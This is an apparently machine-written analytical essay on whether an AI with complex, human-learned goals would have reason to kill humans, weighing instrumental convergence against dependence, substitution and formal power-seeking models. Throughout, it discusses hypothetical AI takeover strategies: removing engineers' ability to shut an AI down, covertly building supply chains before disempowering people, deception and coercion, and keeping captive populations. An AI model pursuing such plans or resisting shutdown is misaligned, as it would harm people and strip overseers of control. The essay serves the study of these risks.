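# Would an AI with complex, human-derived goals have reason to eliminate humans? The arguments from dependence, indirect need and redundancy

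## The argument for eliminating humans and the reply from dependence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue many of the same means. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. Survival and resources are the usual examples of instrumental goals, since an agent can hardly cure a disease or win a chess tournament without them. Many writers on AI safety go on to argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would have reason to eliminate humans, even if nobody gave it a wish to harm them.

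One reply is that AI depends on human work. People run the power stations, make the chips and write the text from which AI systems learn, so an AI that killed them would ruin its own plans. This reply sounds strongest for an AI with complex goals learned from people. A complex goal is a final goal with many components that can conflict, rather than a single quantity to maximise, and at least one of those components seems more likely to require people.

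### From useful resources to dead humans

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include protecting themselves, guarding their goals against alteration and acquiring resources. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and added that such a system has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

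The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the wording that later writers quote. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He also did not expect agents to stop at a modest amount of resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

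In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had earlier imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose designers had mistakenly given it the top goal of making paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. It could have reason to eliminate people without hating them, because they live on the material it would convert and might try to stop it.

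Humans are therefore in the way both because they hold resources and because they pose a threat. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained the threat with the chess robot. If the robot believes that its roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because its utility function (the numerical scoring of outcomes that guides its choices) gives murder no negative weight. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

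The argument has a gap because the usefulness of resources and safety does not settle whether an AI would achieve more by destroying humanity or by continuing to cooperate with it. Bostrom's own conclusion depends on that comparison. In his example, an AI that calculates the decimals of pi turns on humanity when it expects destroying the species to yield more decimals than continued cooperation would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that showing something would help with most goals is different from showing that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but plenty of them do not spend their lives pursuing it.

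*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the argument by saying that it only has to show that humans are a liability to achieving any goal, not that an AI dislikes them. But employees are also a liability, since they draw wages and some of them steal, and firms still hire them because they bring in more than they cost.

Philosophers still dispute the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little about most agents and more about those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and he notes that the existing theorems on resources and power rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, suspects that nobody can repair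 the definition. Proponents of the reply from dependence do not need to settle this dispute, because they grant that an AI will want to survive and have resources, and argue that it depends on humans for both.

### The reply in five premises

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that an AI that wants to survive will notice that it lives in symbiosis with the people who supply its electricity, its components and much of its information, so their survival becomes one of its instrumental goals. *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a blog post, likewise argues that a paperclip maximiser would put staying alive far ahead of making paperclips, because it can't make any more once it is dead, and that staying alive is harder than it seems.

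Written out, the reply has five premises:

1. The agent's final goal needs some thing X.
2. X needs humans.
3. No substitute supplies X more cheaply than humans do.
4. The agent knows this.
5. Losing X would cost the agent more than killing humans would gain it.

If all five premises hold, the agent has on balance no reason to kill humans. A substitute is anything that supplies what humans supply, such as robots, simulations or a small captive population. The premise about knowledge matters because the reply offers no protection against an agent that misjudges its own supply chain. *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive toy model of an AI's reliance on industry, calls the result of such a mistake "a complicated murder-suicide".

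What X is makes a large difference, and the reply comes in three forms accordingly.

**Direct dependence** means that the agent would stop running without work that humans do. For example, when a transformer fails at a data centre, a technician replaces it. Without technicians, the machines would eventually shut down.

**Indirect necessity** means that the agent's goals depend, through one or more intermediate steps, on something humans produce. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another forum essay, imagines a paperclip maximiser that may one day meet a rival screwdriver maximiser spreading through space. To prepare, it should learn every pattern it can. Human civilisation is the richest known source of patterns that the AI did not generate itself, so killing people would destroy training data.

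**Redundancy** is the value of humans as a second, differently built system that could survive or repair what the AI cannot. If every copy of an AI shared a flaw that stopped them all on the same day, human engineers, who do not share the flaw, could restart them.

Even an AI with a simple goal could depend directly on humans, since even a paperclip maximiser needs power. This dependence lasts only until there is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could survive and keep growing if every human died. The AI might still need new information from humans after that point, or value them as a backup, though a backup may not require eight billion people.

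### Learned from humans, or about humans

A human-derived goal is one that an agent acquired from human text, feedback or culture. The phrase describes where the goal came from, but people often take it to describe what the goal is about, and this confusion makes the reply from dependence seem much more plausible than it is.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the extermination scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal. It argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) takes its values mostly from the people who wrote its training texts. Even if this is right, where a goal came from doesn't determine what it is about. A program that studies human chess games learns from people to aim for checkmate, but checkmate has nothing to do with people, and the program could keep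 playing against a copy of itself after the last human had died. A goal can also be about humans without being learned from their texts, as it would be if a programmer wrote a rule by hand to keep a billion humans alive.

A goal about humans also does not always require living humans. An AI that had learned to value human literature might be satisfied with a library. One that had learned to value human approval might get more of it from simulated people, whom it could make approve whenever it wanted. Anyone who argues that an AI will keep us alive because it learned its values from us has to show that those values concern people, that only living people can satisfy them, and that they carry enough weight against everything else the AI wants.

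Complex goals do not by themselves give an AI a reason to keep humans. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume an AI with anything from a hundred to ten million strange goals. They expect that happy, living, free humans would not be the best way to fulfil any of them. This claim about what the goals contain is open to challenge for a system that learned from human writing, much of which is about how to treat other people. But they are right that adding goals can work for or against humans, since each new goal might need people but might also give the AI another use for the land and energy they take up.

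### Killing compared with the alternatives

An inequality puts the trade-off in compact form. Compared with leaving people as they are, killing them pays an agent only if

R + T > D + B + V

where each letter stands for an amount of value by the agent's own lights.

- **R, resources freed.** This covers the land, energy and matter that people use, along with the cost of keeping the Earth habitable for them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, observes that an AI developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. Sparing them would mean some delay, and the delay belongs in R.
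- **T, threat removed.** People might switch the AI off or damage it. They might also build a rival AI, which If Anyone Builds It treats as the urgent worry, because a rival could force the AI to share the universe's resources or destroy it outright.
- **D, lost inputs.** This is the work and information that humans supply, less whatever a substitute can replace. Direct dependence and indirect necessity both enter here.
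- **B, lost backup.** This is the value of redundancy.
- **V, final value placed on humans.** An agent with a large V spares people because it cares about them.

The reply from dependence is about D and B. V is a separate hope, which Omohundro was relying on when he recommended building "prosocial terms" into an AI's utility function. An attempt to kill humans can also fail and bring retaliation, and that risk has to be subtracted from the left-hand side.

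Passing this test does not make killing the best plan, because the agent could instead rule people, keep a few alive, or replace them gradually. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay that draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, argues that such an AGI would be much more likely to cooperate with humans or purposely avoid them than to subjugate or eradicate them.

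Some invented numbers illustrate how the options can differ in value. Let R = 2, T = 6, D = 3, B = 1 and V = 0, so the inequality holds because 8 exceeds 4. Ruling everyone removes 5 units of threat, uses half a unit on policing, and keeps both the work and the backup. Keeping only a small captive group leaves the agent with 1.9 units of resources, removes 5.9 units of threat, uses 0.1 units on upkeep, and preserves half the backup. But the group cannot run the world's industry, so the agent loses all of D. The right-hand column repeats the sums for a time when robots do the work and D is zero.

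| Option | Net gain while humans do the work | Net gain once robots do it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people free | 0 | 0 |
| Rule everyone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Keep a small captive group | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Kill everyone | 4 | 7 |

Killing everyone satisfies the inequality in both columns, but it isn't the highest-scoring option in either. A small change would put it first in the right-hand column: if B were zero, it would lead by 8 to 7.7. The option that now scores higher in that column, keeping a small captive group, still means death for nearly everyone.

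An AI that can wait may also go from needing humans to not needing them, by gradually replacing them. *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* includes a setting called "strategic delay", which controls how far the AI holds off disrupting human industry until its own machine industry is mature. Depending on the settings, the two industries collapse together, the machines become able to sustain themselves, or the AI continues to need people. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it shows which quantities matter but not how large they are.

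Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to first build supply chains and factories under its own control, if necessary by hiring people for small tasks that arouse no suspicion, and only then remove humans' ability to interfere. They accept that an early AI would depend on people, but they treat this dependence as temporary. Bostrom had warned in 2012 against relying on instrumental reasons for safety, because an AI that cooperates because doing so serves its goals will stop as soon as it expects destruction to serve them better.

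### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction means that every human dies. Loss of control means that humans can no longer stop, correct or overrule the AI, whether or not they survive. Tarsney separates the two when he lists ways a power-seeking AI might cause catastrophe: humanity's disempowerment might itself be a catastrophe, the AI's final goals might be ruinous for people, or the AI might wipe people out or enslave them to secure its position. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* instead distinguishes extinction from mass death, arguing that a takeover would probably kill large fractions of humanity but is unlikely to kill everyone.

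The reply from dependence can show that an AI has reason not to eliminate humans without showing that humans would keep control of it. Dependence may even make loss of control more likely, because the engineers who keep an AI running can also cut its power. D and T therefore tend to be large together, and an AI in that position has reason to keep the engineers working but take away their ability to shut it down.

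*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* offers farm animals as a reassuring parallel. People need cows, pigs and chickens, so they breed and feed them instead of hunting them to extinction. A commenter replied by pointing to battery hens and suggesting that an AI might breed people clever enough for repair work but too dim to resist. The essay doesn't envisage humans governing themselves under a protective AI either. To keep people from nuclear war or engineered viruses, the AI might deceive and coerce them and ignore privacy laws.

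The more hopeful forecast, cooperation or avoidance, is based on studying how agents with power over each other come to coexist. Humans have such power as long as they can withhold work that the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere.

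## Formal models of when an agent leaves humans alone

The physicist Frank Tipler expected a powerful AI with no interest in people to ignore them, because he thought resources were so abundant that it would not need ours. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent would leave part of the universe untouched.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

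The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent allocates resources from a shared pool to the regions, and a region's allocation determines which actions the agent can take there. Without a spacecraft, for instance, it cannot affect a distant planet. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology as well as energy and matter.

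The agent wants the universe to end up in the state it values most. Its utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is constant. A city and the bare rock left after its demolition would then add the same amount to the total.

An agent can still have a use for a region to which it is indifferent. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns whatever resources it borrows and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to build but eventually give it back. Lemma 1 shows that an indifferent agent can add a cheap lunch to its plans without lowering its score, provided that the lunch needs only resources that would otherwise be idle. Because the lunch returns what it borrows, the agent can still carry out its plans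 in the other regions, which end up in the same states as before. Only the region to which the agent is indifferent changes, so the score stays the same.

Lemma 1 shows only that taking resources would not lower the agent's score. The main theorem shows that if the resources from a cheap lunch in one region would let the agent achieve more in the other regions than it ever could without them, then every optimal plan includes at least one action that produces new resources from that region. An extension covers an agent that cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's state can change the agent's score by at most 3 units, and the resources would earn it more than 3 units elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

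An agent can produce new resources from a region without killing the inhabitants. Buying chips from a human factory would satisfy the theorem just as well as tearing the factory down for metal, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only as long as trade yields more than force.

### Why valuing the human region may not save it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that each contain 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, but burning permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it values a 1 in each region. We can imagine humans living in one region, with their own preferences about its cells.

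If the human region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to fix, every optimal plan burns all of the region's cells or all but one. If a plan left more than one unburned, the agent could have burned more cells to fix another 0 in a region it values.

A positive weight does not make the region safe. The agent still burns its cells or sets them to 1, again with at most one exception, because it values 1s rather than the pattern the inhabitants wanted. It may even burn cells that it values. If the only fuel left is a 1 in one region, and a region with a higher weight has a 0, the agent burns the 1 to fix the 0. So for an AI to spare people because its goals refer to them, it also has to want roughly what people want for themselves.

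The toy world is much simpler than ours. In particular, the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, which matters a lot for the reply from dependence. It needs no electricity or repairs, and nothing can kill it unless a modeller adds a rule for this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest such a rule, under which the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect once certain regions enter certain states. If one of those states were a human region with nobody alive in it, the agent would depend directly on people and would spare them for as long as it had anything left to do.

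### When the value of one region depends on another

Defenders of the reply from dependence for complex goals should deny that utility is a sum of this kind. In a sum, each region contributes the same amount whatever happens in the others, and many human goals don't work this way. A comedian wants good jokes and an audience, and the jokes are worth little to her in an empty theatre. If an AI had learned a goal like hers, a region full of its jokes would lose most of its value once there were no people in the neighbouring region. Even if the AI placed no separate value on people living, stripping their region would lower its utility elsewhere. The proof of Lemma 1 would then fail, because stripping the region would change the total.

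But most of the reply doesn't need such a goal, because human work can already count as a resource in the model. An agent that employs people might receive a batch of computer chips at every time step. If it strips their region, it gets one large batch of metal and no more chips. Even an agent indifferent to people will spare them if the chips let it achieve more than the metal would. New information from people can also count as a resource.

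An invented example shows how the choice can go either way. An agent has 100 units of resources, each worth one unit of value to it, and would gain 5 more by stripping the human region.

- If it is indifferent to people and doesn't need them, it strips the region, because 105 is more than 100.
- If a tenth of all its value needs human input, stripping leaves it with nine-tenths of 105, which is 94.5. It spares the region.
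- If a substitute for that input costs 3 units, stripping leaves it with 102. It strips the region again.

In the previous section's inequality, R is 5, and the substitute reduces D from 10.5 to 3. With these numbers, the agent spares people only if more than about 4.8% of its value depends on them and no substitute reduces D below 5.

Human input becomes more valuable to this agent as it grows richer, but that does not protect people if the agent has a substitute that takes few resources. With 1,000 units, the agent would lose about 100 units of value if it stripped the region for a gain of 5 and did without human input. With the substitute, it would still come out 2 units ahead. If the substitute were a small captive population, the agent could strip the region without killing everybody.

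### What "most reward functions" means

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what would be best for agents with many different goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, given by a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

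They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

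The theorems use "most" reward functions in a technical sense. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its values among the states count for the claim as against it.

For example, suppose that a very patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. The four final states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The 4 falls on shutdown in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. Staying on is best in the other 18 because there are three rooms and only one way to be shut down. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man and conclude that optimal players tend to avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, even though most of these look nothing like the game's own scoring.

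The theorems do not extend easily to killing humans. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. Their results can also imply restraint. In another of their examples, optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend to avoid breaking it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Humanity would be much harder to replace than a vase, so an agent that people could not switch off would have a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible to them.

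A result about most goals also may not apply to goals learned from people. Counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, but training makes some far more likely than others. If developers put the highest reward on shutdown nine times out of ten, their agents would shut down nine times out of ten, and the 18 cases out of 24 would not help us predict that. Shuffling a goal that ranks healthy, happy people highest produces a huge number of goals that rank some particular heap of rubble highest, and an AI trained on novels is unlikely to learn one of those. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that an agent maximises its own values, not the shuffled versions.

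The best reply is that a goal learned from people could still easily be among the majority that favour seeking power. People avoid death and gather resources, and they write about both at length. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result from perfect optimisers to a range of other decision procedures, some of them based on learning. A procedure only has to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can point it at different outcomes.

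### Randomly drawn desires

Counting shuffles doesn't show how strongly an agent with unknown desires would lean towards killing people. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy her desires. Each number has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. He also assumes that the numbers are independent, so we can't infer how much Sia likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

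In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If the acts are killing everyone and sparing everyone, the odds are even. But Gallow finds three biases when she has more options or makes a series of decisions, and he doubts that any of them clearly leads to human extinction:

- **Sia favours acts that leave less to chance.** A world without humans might be more predictable, but an attempt to kill them might not be, because their response is hard to foresee. This result needs an extra assumption, that the random numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).
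- **She favours acts that allow more choices later.** People might limit her choices by switching her off, but dealing with other thinking agents also creates decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer.
- **She often favours keeping her present desires.** People might try to change those desires, but they might also help to satisfy them.

The second bias is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Since roulette can lead to more choices, she may be more likely to play it. He also points out that a bias towards an act does not make the act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

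*The Veto Variable* replies that the biases remain on Gallow's own analysis, and that their size is an open question. A better objection is to his assumption of independence, which implies that we can learn nothing from how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips about how much she likes the same world with one extra speck of dust. But an agent that wants paperclips would want them in both worlds. Steel and energy would then be useful to her in both, so resources should matter more often than his model implies. As Tarsney remarks, a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would also be more than enough to worry about.

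The objection to independence doesn't favour either side of the debate about human-derived goals. Desires come in related groups, so an AI that learned to care about one person's welfare would probably care about other people's too, but one that learned to want control over one thing might also want control over many.

### Killing people rather than doing what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, looks for a mistake in an earlier step of the argument. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, but asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify the baseline against which "more likely" is measured.

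Comparing an act with doing nothing fails to show whether it promotes a goal when doing nothing is itself the way to achieve that goal. An applicant who will get a job only if he doesn't contact the hiring committee gets it by doing nothing, but doing nothing can't make his chances better than they would be if he did nothing. Sharadin instead compares each act with a stated alternative, so waiting *rather than* writing to the committee promotes the applicant's goal.

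This means that some claims that sound alarming are harmless. Cooking and eating people rather than poison would help a man called Brett get almost anything he wants, but we would need to worry only if he were likely to face that choice. Sharadin argues that the same is true of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none helps with almost any goal, but an AI will rarely have to choose between the two. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but it doesn't help with every goal. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop can get it as easily with one dollar as with a million.

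Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain, but acquiring a warehouse doesn't, because it adds nothing to the count. The view seems to leave out ordinary preparation, such as buying a ticket for a journey, and Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability.

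It helps to ask what the AI would do with humans instead of killing them. As in the previous section's invented example, an AI could have a reason to kill people rather than leave them free, but no reason to kill them rather than rule them.

Sharadin has more difficulty with open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, because more resources always seem useful for them. He answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to get them, since the attempt is difficult and can go disastrously wrong.

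His answer about the number of open-ended goals is weak when the goal is complex, because one open-ended component may be enough to give the AI a use for more resources. Suppose an AI has a hundred goals and can fully satisfy ninety-nine of them for a dollar each. If the last is to discover as many truths as possible, the AI can use all its remaining money for that. His point about the difficulty of getting resources is stronger, but it gives the AI a reason to spare people only while taking more would be difficult or risky.

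### When power-seeking is predictable

Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent if we know almost nothing about its goals. In his model, an agent follows a path through a tree of decisions and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point it can bring about a range of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. The wider this range, the more power the agent has. He draws the agent's goals at random without favouring any outcome in advance. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

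If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option. If the first option widens the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney treats survival as an example of more power, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could normally get by doing nothing.

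Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and comparing the options by power may then not predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one should take A, which guarantees a good result, while B gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case like this.

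His predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would make almost any goal easier to achieve, so an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to gain it. We can conclude much less from the mathematics about a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is dangerous and the agent cannot dominate.

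The main weakness in applying this to real AI systems is the assumption that we know nothing about their goals. Tarsney doesn't argue that their goals will be anything like random, and he allows that their values might make them unwilling to seek power. He suggests that if we are truly ignorant, an AI is as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it. But developers choose how to train these systems and can test the results, so they aren't completely ignorant.

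More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer, as would probably happen if people wanted to shut down an AI that wanted to keep running.

In this framework, an AI that depends directly on humans would lose power by killing them, because it would soon die too, and a dead agent has only one lottery available. For a self-sufficient AI, killing people would remove some possibilities, such as learning something new from them, and add others that they might have prevented. Neither set of possibilities would contain the other, so whether to kill people would depend on the AI's goals. An AI that kept humans alive but had nearly absolute power over them would keep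 both kinds of possibility open. Loss of human control is therefore easier to predict from Tarsney's results than extinction. People could do little to threaten an AI with that much power, so T would be close to zero, and the AI would have to weigh the resources they use against its remaining reasons to keep them.

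## Conceptual arguments on whether complex goals require humans

An AI that no longer needs human labour may still want something that only people can provide. Defenders of the argument from dependence think this becomes more likely the more things the AI wants. They are right, but an AI that wants many things also cares less about each one.

### A hundred components

Suppose an AI's final goal has 100 components, and each independently has a 1% chance of requiring humans. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 1,000 components, that chance is above 99.9%.

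Now suppose that the 100 components have equal weight and exactly one of them needs humans. If the AI kills everyone, it loses 1% of what it values but gains the land and energy that people were using. If those resources improve its results on the other 99 components by just over 1%, it is better off overall.

If each component of an AI's goal has a 1% chance of needing humans, then on average 1% of the goal's weight needs them, however many components there are. An AI whose goal has one component has a 1% chance of needing people for everything it wants. An AI whose goal has 1,000 components will almost certainly need people for something, but typically for only about ten components. The second AI is much more likely to have a reason to spare us, but that reason is much weaker than the first AI's would be if it needed us.

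A weak reason may still be enough if the AI would gain very little by killing people. The 1% figure is also invented, and could be far too low for an AI that learned its goals from novels and conversations. If 30% of the weight needed humans, the AI would have to do 43% better on the rest to make up for losing them. The components are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that needs people for friendship probably needs them for conversation and romance too. This correlation makes it less likely that any component needs humans, but increases how much the AI would lose by killing them if one does.

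The same arithmetic can count against people, since a single open-ended component can give an AI a use for ever more resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. They count among these goals any that the AI is never certain it has achieved, and any that involve protecting something forever. An AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could keep building defences against anyone who might paint it blue. If each of 100 components has a 1% chance of being open-ended, there is again a 63% chance that at least one is.

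Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI would want all the universe's remaining resources for that one component. It might, but a component with little weight can add only a little to the total. Suppose the AI has 100 equally weighted components, and has fully satisfied 99 and half satisfied the last. Seizing everything could gain it at most 0.5%, and it would lose 1% if any of the other components needed people. This defence fails if the value of the last component has no upper limit. An AI that values every extra digit of pi as much as the one before can always gain more from extra resources, and the value of the digits will eventually far exceed that of the other 99 components.

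### Makers and ingredients

An AI's goal might require humans because they make something it wants, such as art, or because they are part of the goal itself, as when the AI wants people to approve of what it does. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a machine that makes exactly what people make. An AI that wants good paintings could switch to the machine and lose nothing, but one that wants people to enjoy its paintings would still need the people.

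If people are only a cause of what the AI values, they count in the elimination inequality towards D, the lost inputs, and a substitute can reduce D to almost nothing. If the goal itself includes people, they count towards V, the final value that the AI places on humans, which better technology does not reduce.

A goal that involves humans looks much safer than one that doesn't, but it may not specify which humans, how many, or in what condition. For example, "human approval" can mean several things, and an AI would treat people very differently depending on which meaning it pursued.

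| What the AI wants | A way to get it |
|---|---|
| At least one human approves | Keep one contented person |
| Average approval is as high as possible | Keep only the people who are easiest to please |
| Total approval is as high as possible | Breed vast numbers of people who approve of everything |
| Everyone alive today approves | Keep everyone alive, and please or deceive them |

Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list of possible outcomes in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies in a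 simulation, where the first to master the controls would become permanent dictators.

They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. Several leave humans alive, so they do more to show that we could survive without having a good life than that we would die out. We should also be suspicious of them, because almost any human reader would see at once that they are not what the phrase means. An AI that learned the phrase from people would probably see this too, though it could know what people mean by freedom without wanting them to have it.

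### Schmidhuber's curious AI

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has an account, based on data compression, of why an AI might take an interest in humans. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) proposes that intelligent agents do, or should, store everything they observe and look for short programs that reproduce it. Data that an agent can compress well seems simple or beautiful to it. For example, a symmetrical face takes less information to describe because one half is the mirror image of the other.

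An agent finds data interesting when it is still getting better at compressing it. It soon gives up on television static, which it can't compress, and it has nothing left to learn from a tune it knows by heart. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats interestingness as a guide to where further compression progress is likely. An agent rewarded for such progress has a reason to seek out science and art, which people produce.

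In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that Schmidhuber expected such an AI to be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. He was less reassuring in a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He said that AIs would be extremely interested in people "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", but that in the long run they would be much more interested in each other and would move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth.

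On Schmidhuber's account, an AI would be curious about humans only until it understood them. After that, human safety would depend on the AI preferring to be elsewhere. He pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs and have no wish to exterminate them. But he also acknowledged that humans have wiped out many species by accident, which is roughly what his critics fear AI would do to humans.

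### xAI's truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk made a similar proposal when he launched his AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Dezeen reported that he expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity".

Musk gave a fuller argument in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity, and that killing everyone would destroy that information in return for only a tiny increase in its number of robots or solar cells. Host Dwarkesh Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. Patel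 then suggested that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot.

Musk's argument is better than his slogan because he compares what the AI would lose with what it would gain. In the inequality's terms, he thinks R is tiny and D is larger. But he leaves out T, the threat that people might pose. An AI could also keep most of the information with far fewer than eight billion people. Musk doesn't expect humans to stay in charge either, and told Patel that it would be foolish to assume we could control something vastly more intelligent than ourselves.

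### The substitution reply

Yudkowsky and Soares think both proposals make the same mistake. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates it with a deliberately neutral example, an AI that cares about symmetry. Perhaps this AI would want to keep us, because we have matching left and right sides and make a lot of car wheels.

The first answer is that humans are a poor source of symmetry, and an AI could get more of it by rearranging the atoms in our bodies into something more symmetrical and turning our cities into factories for symmetrical objects.

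They then suppose that the AI has an odd idea of symmetry, by which humans score very highly. The people alive today still wouldn't be the best humans for its purposes. It could clone the most symmetrical person repeatedly or engineer better ones. And since letting people move around freely would take more resources than confining them, it would probably keep them in something like a farm.

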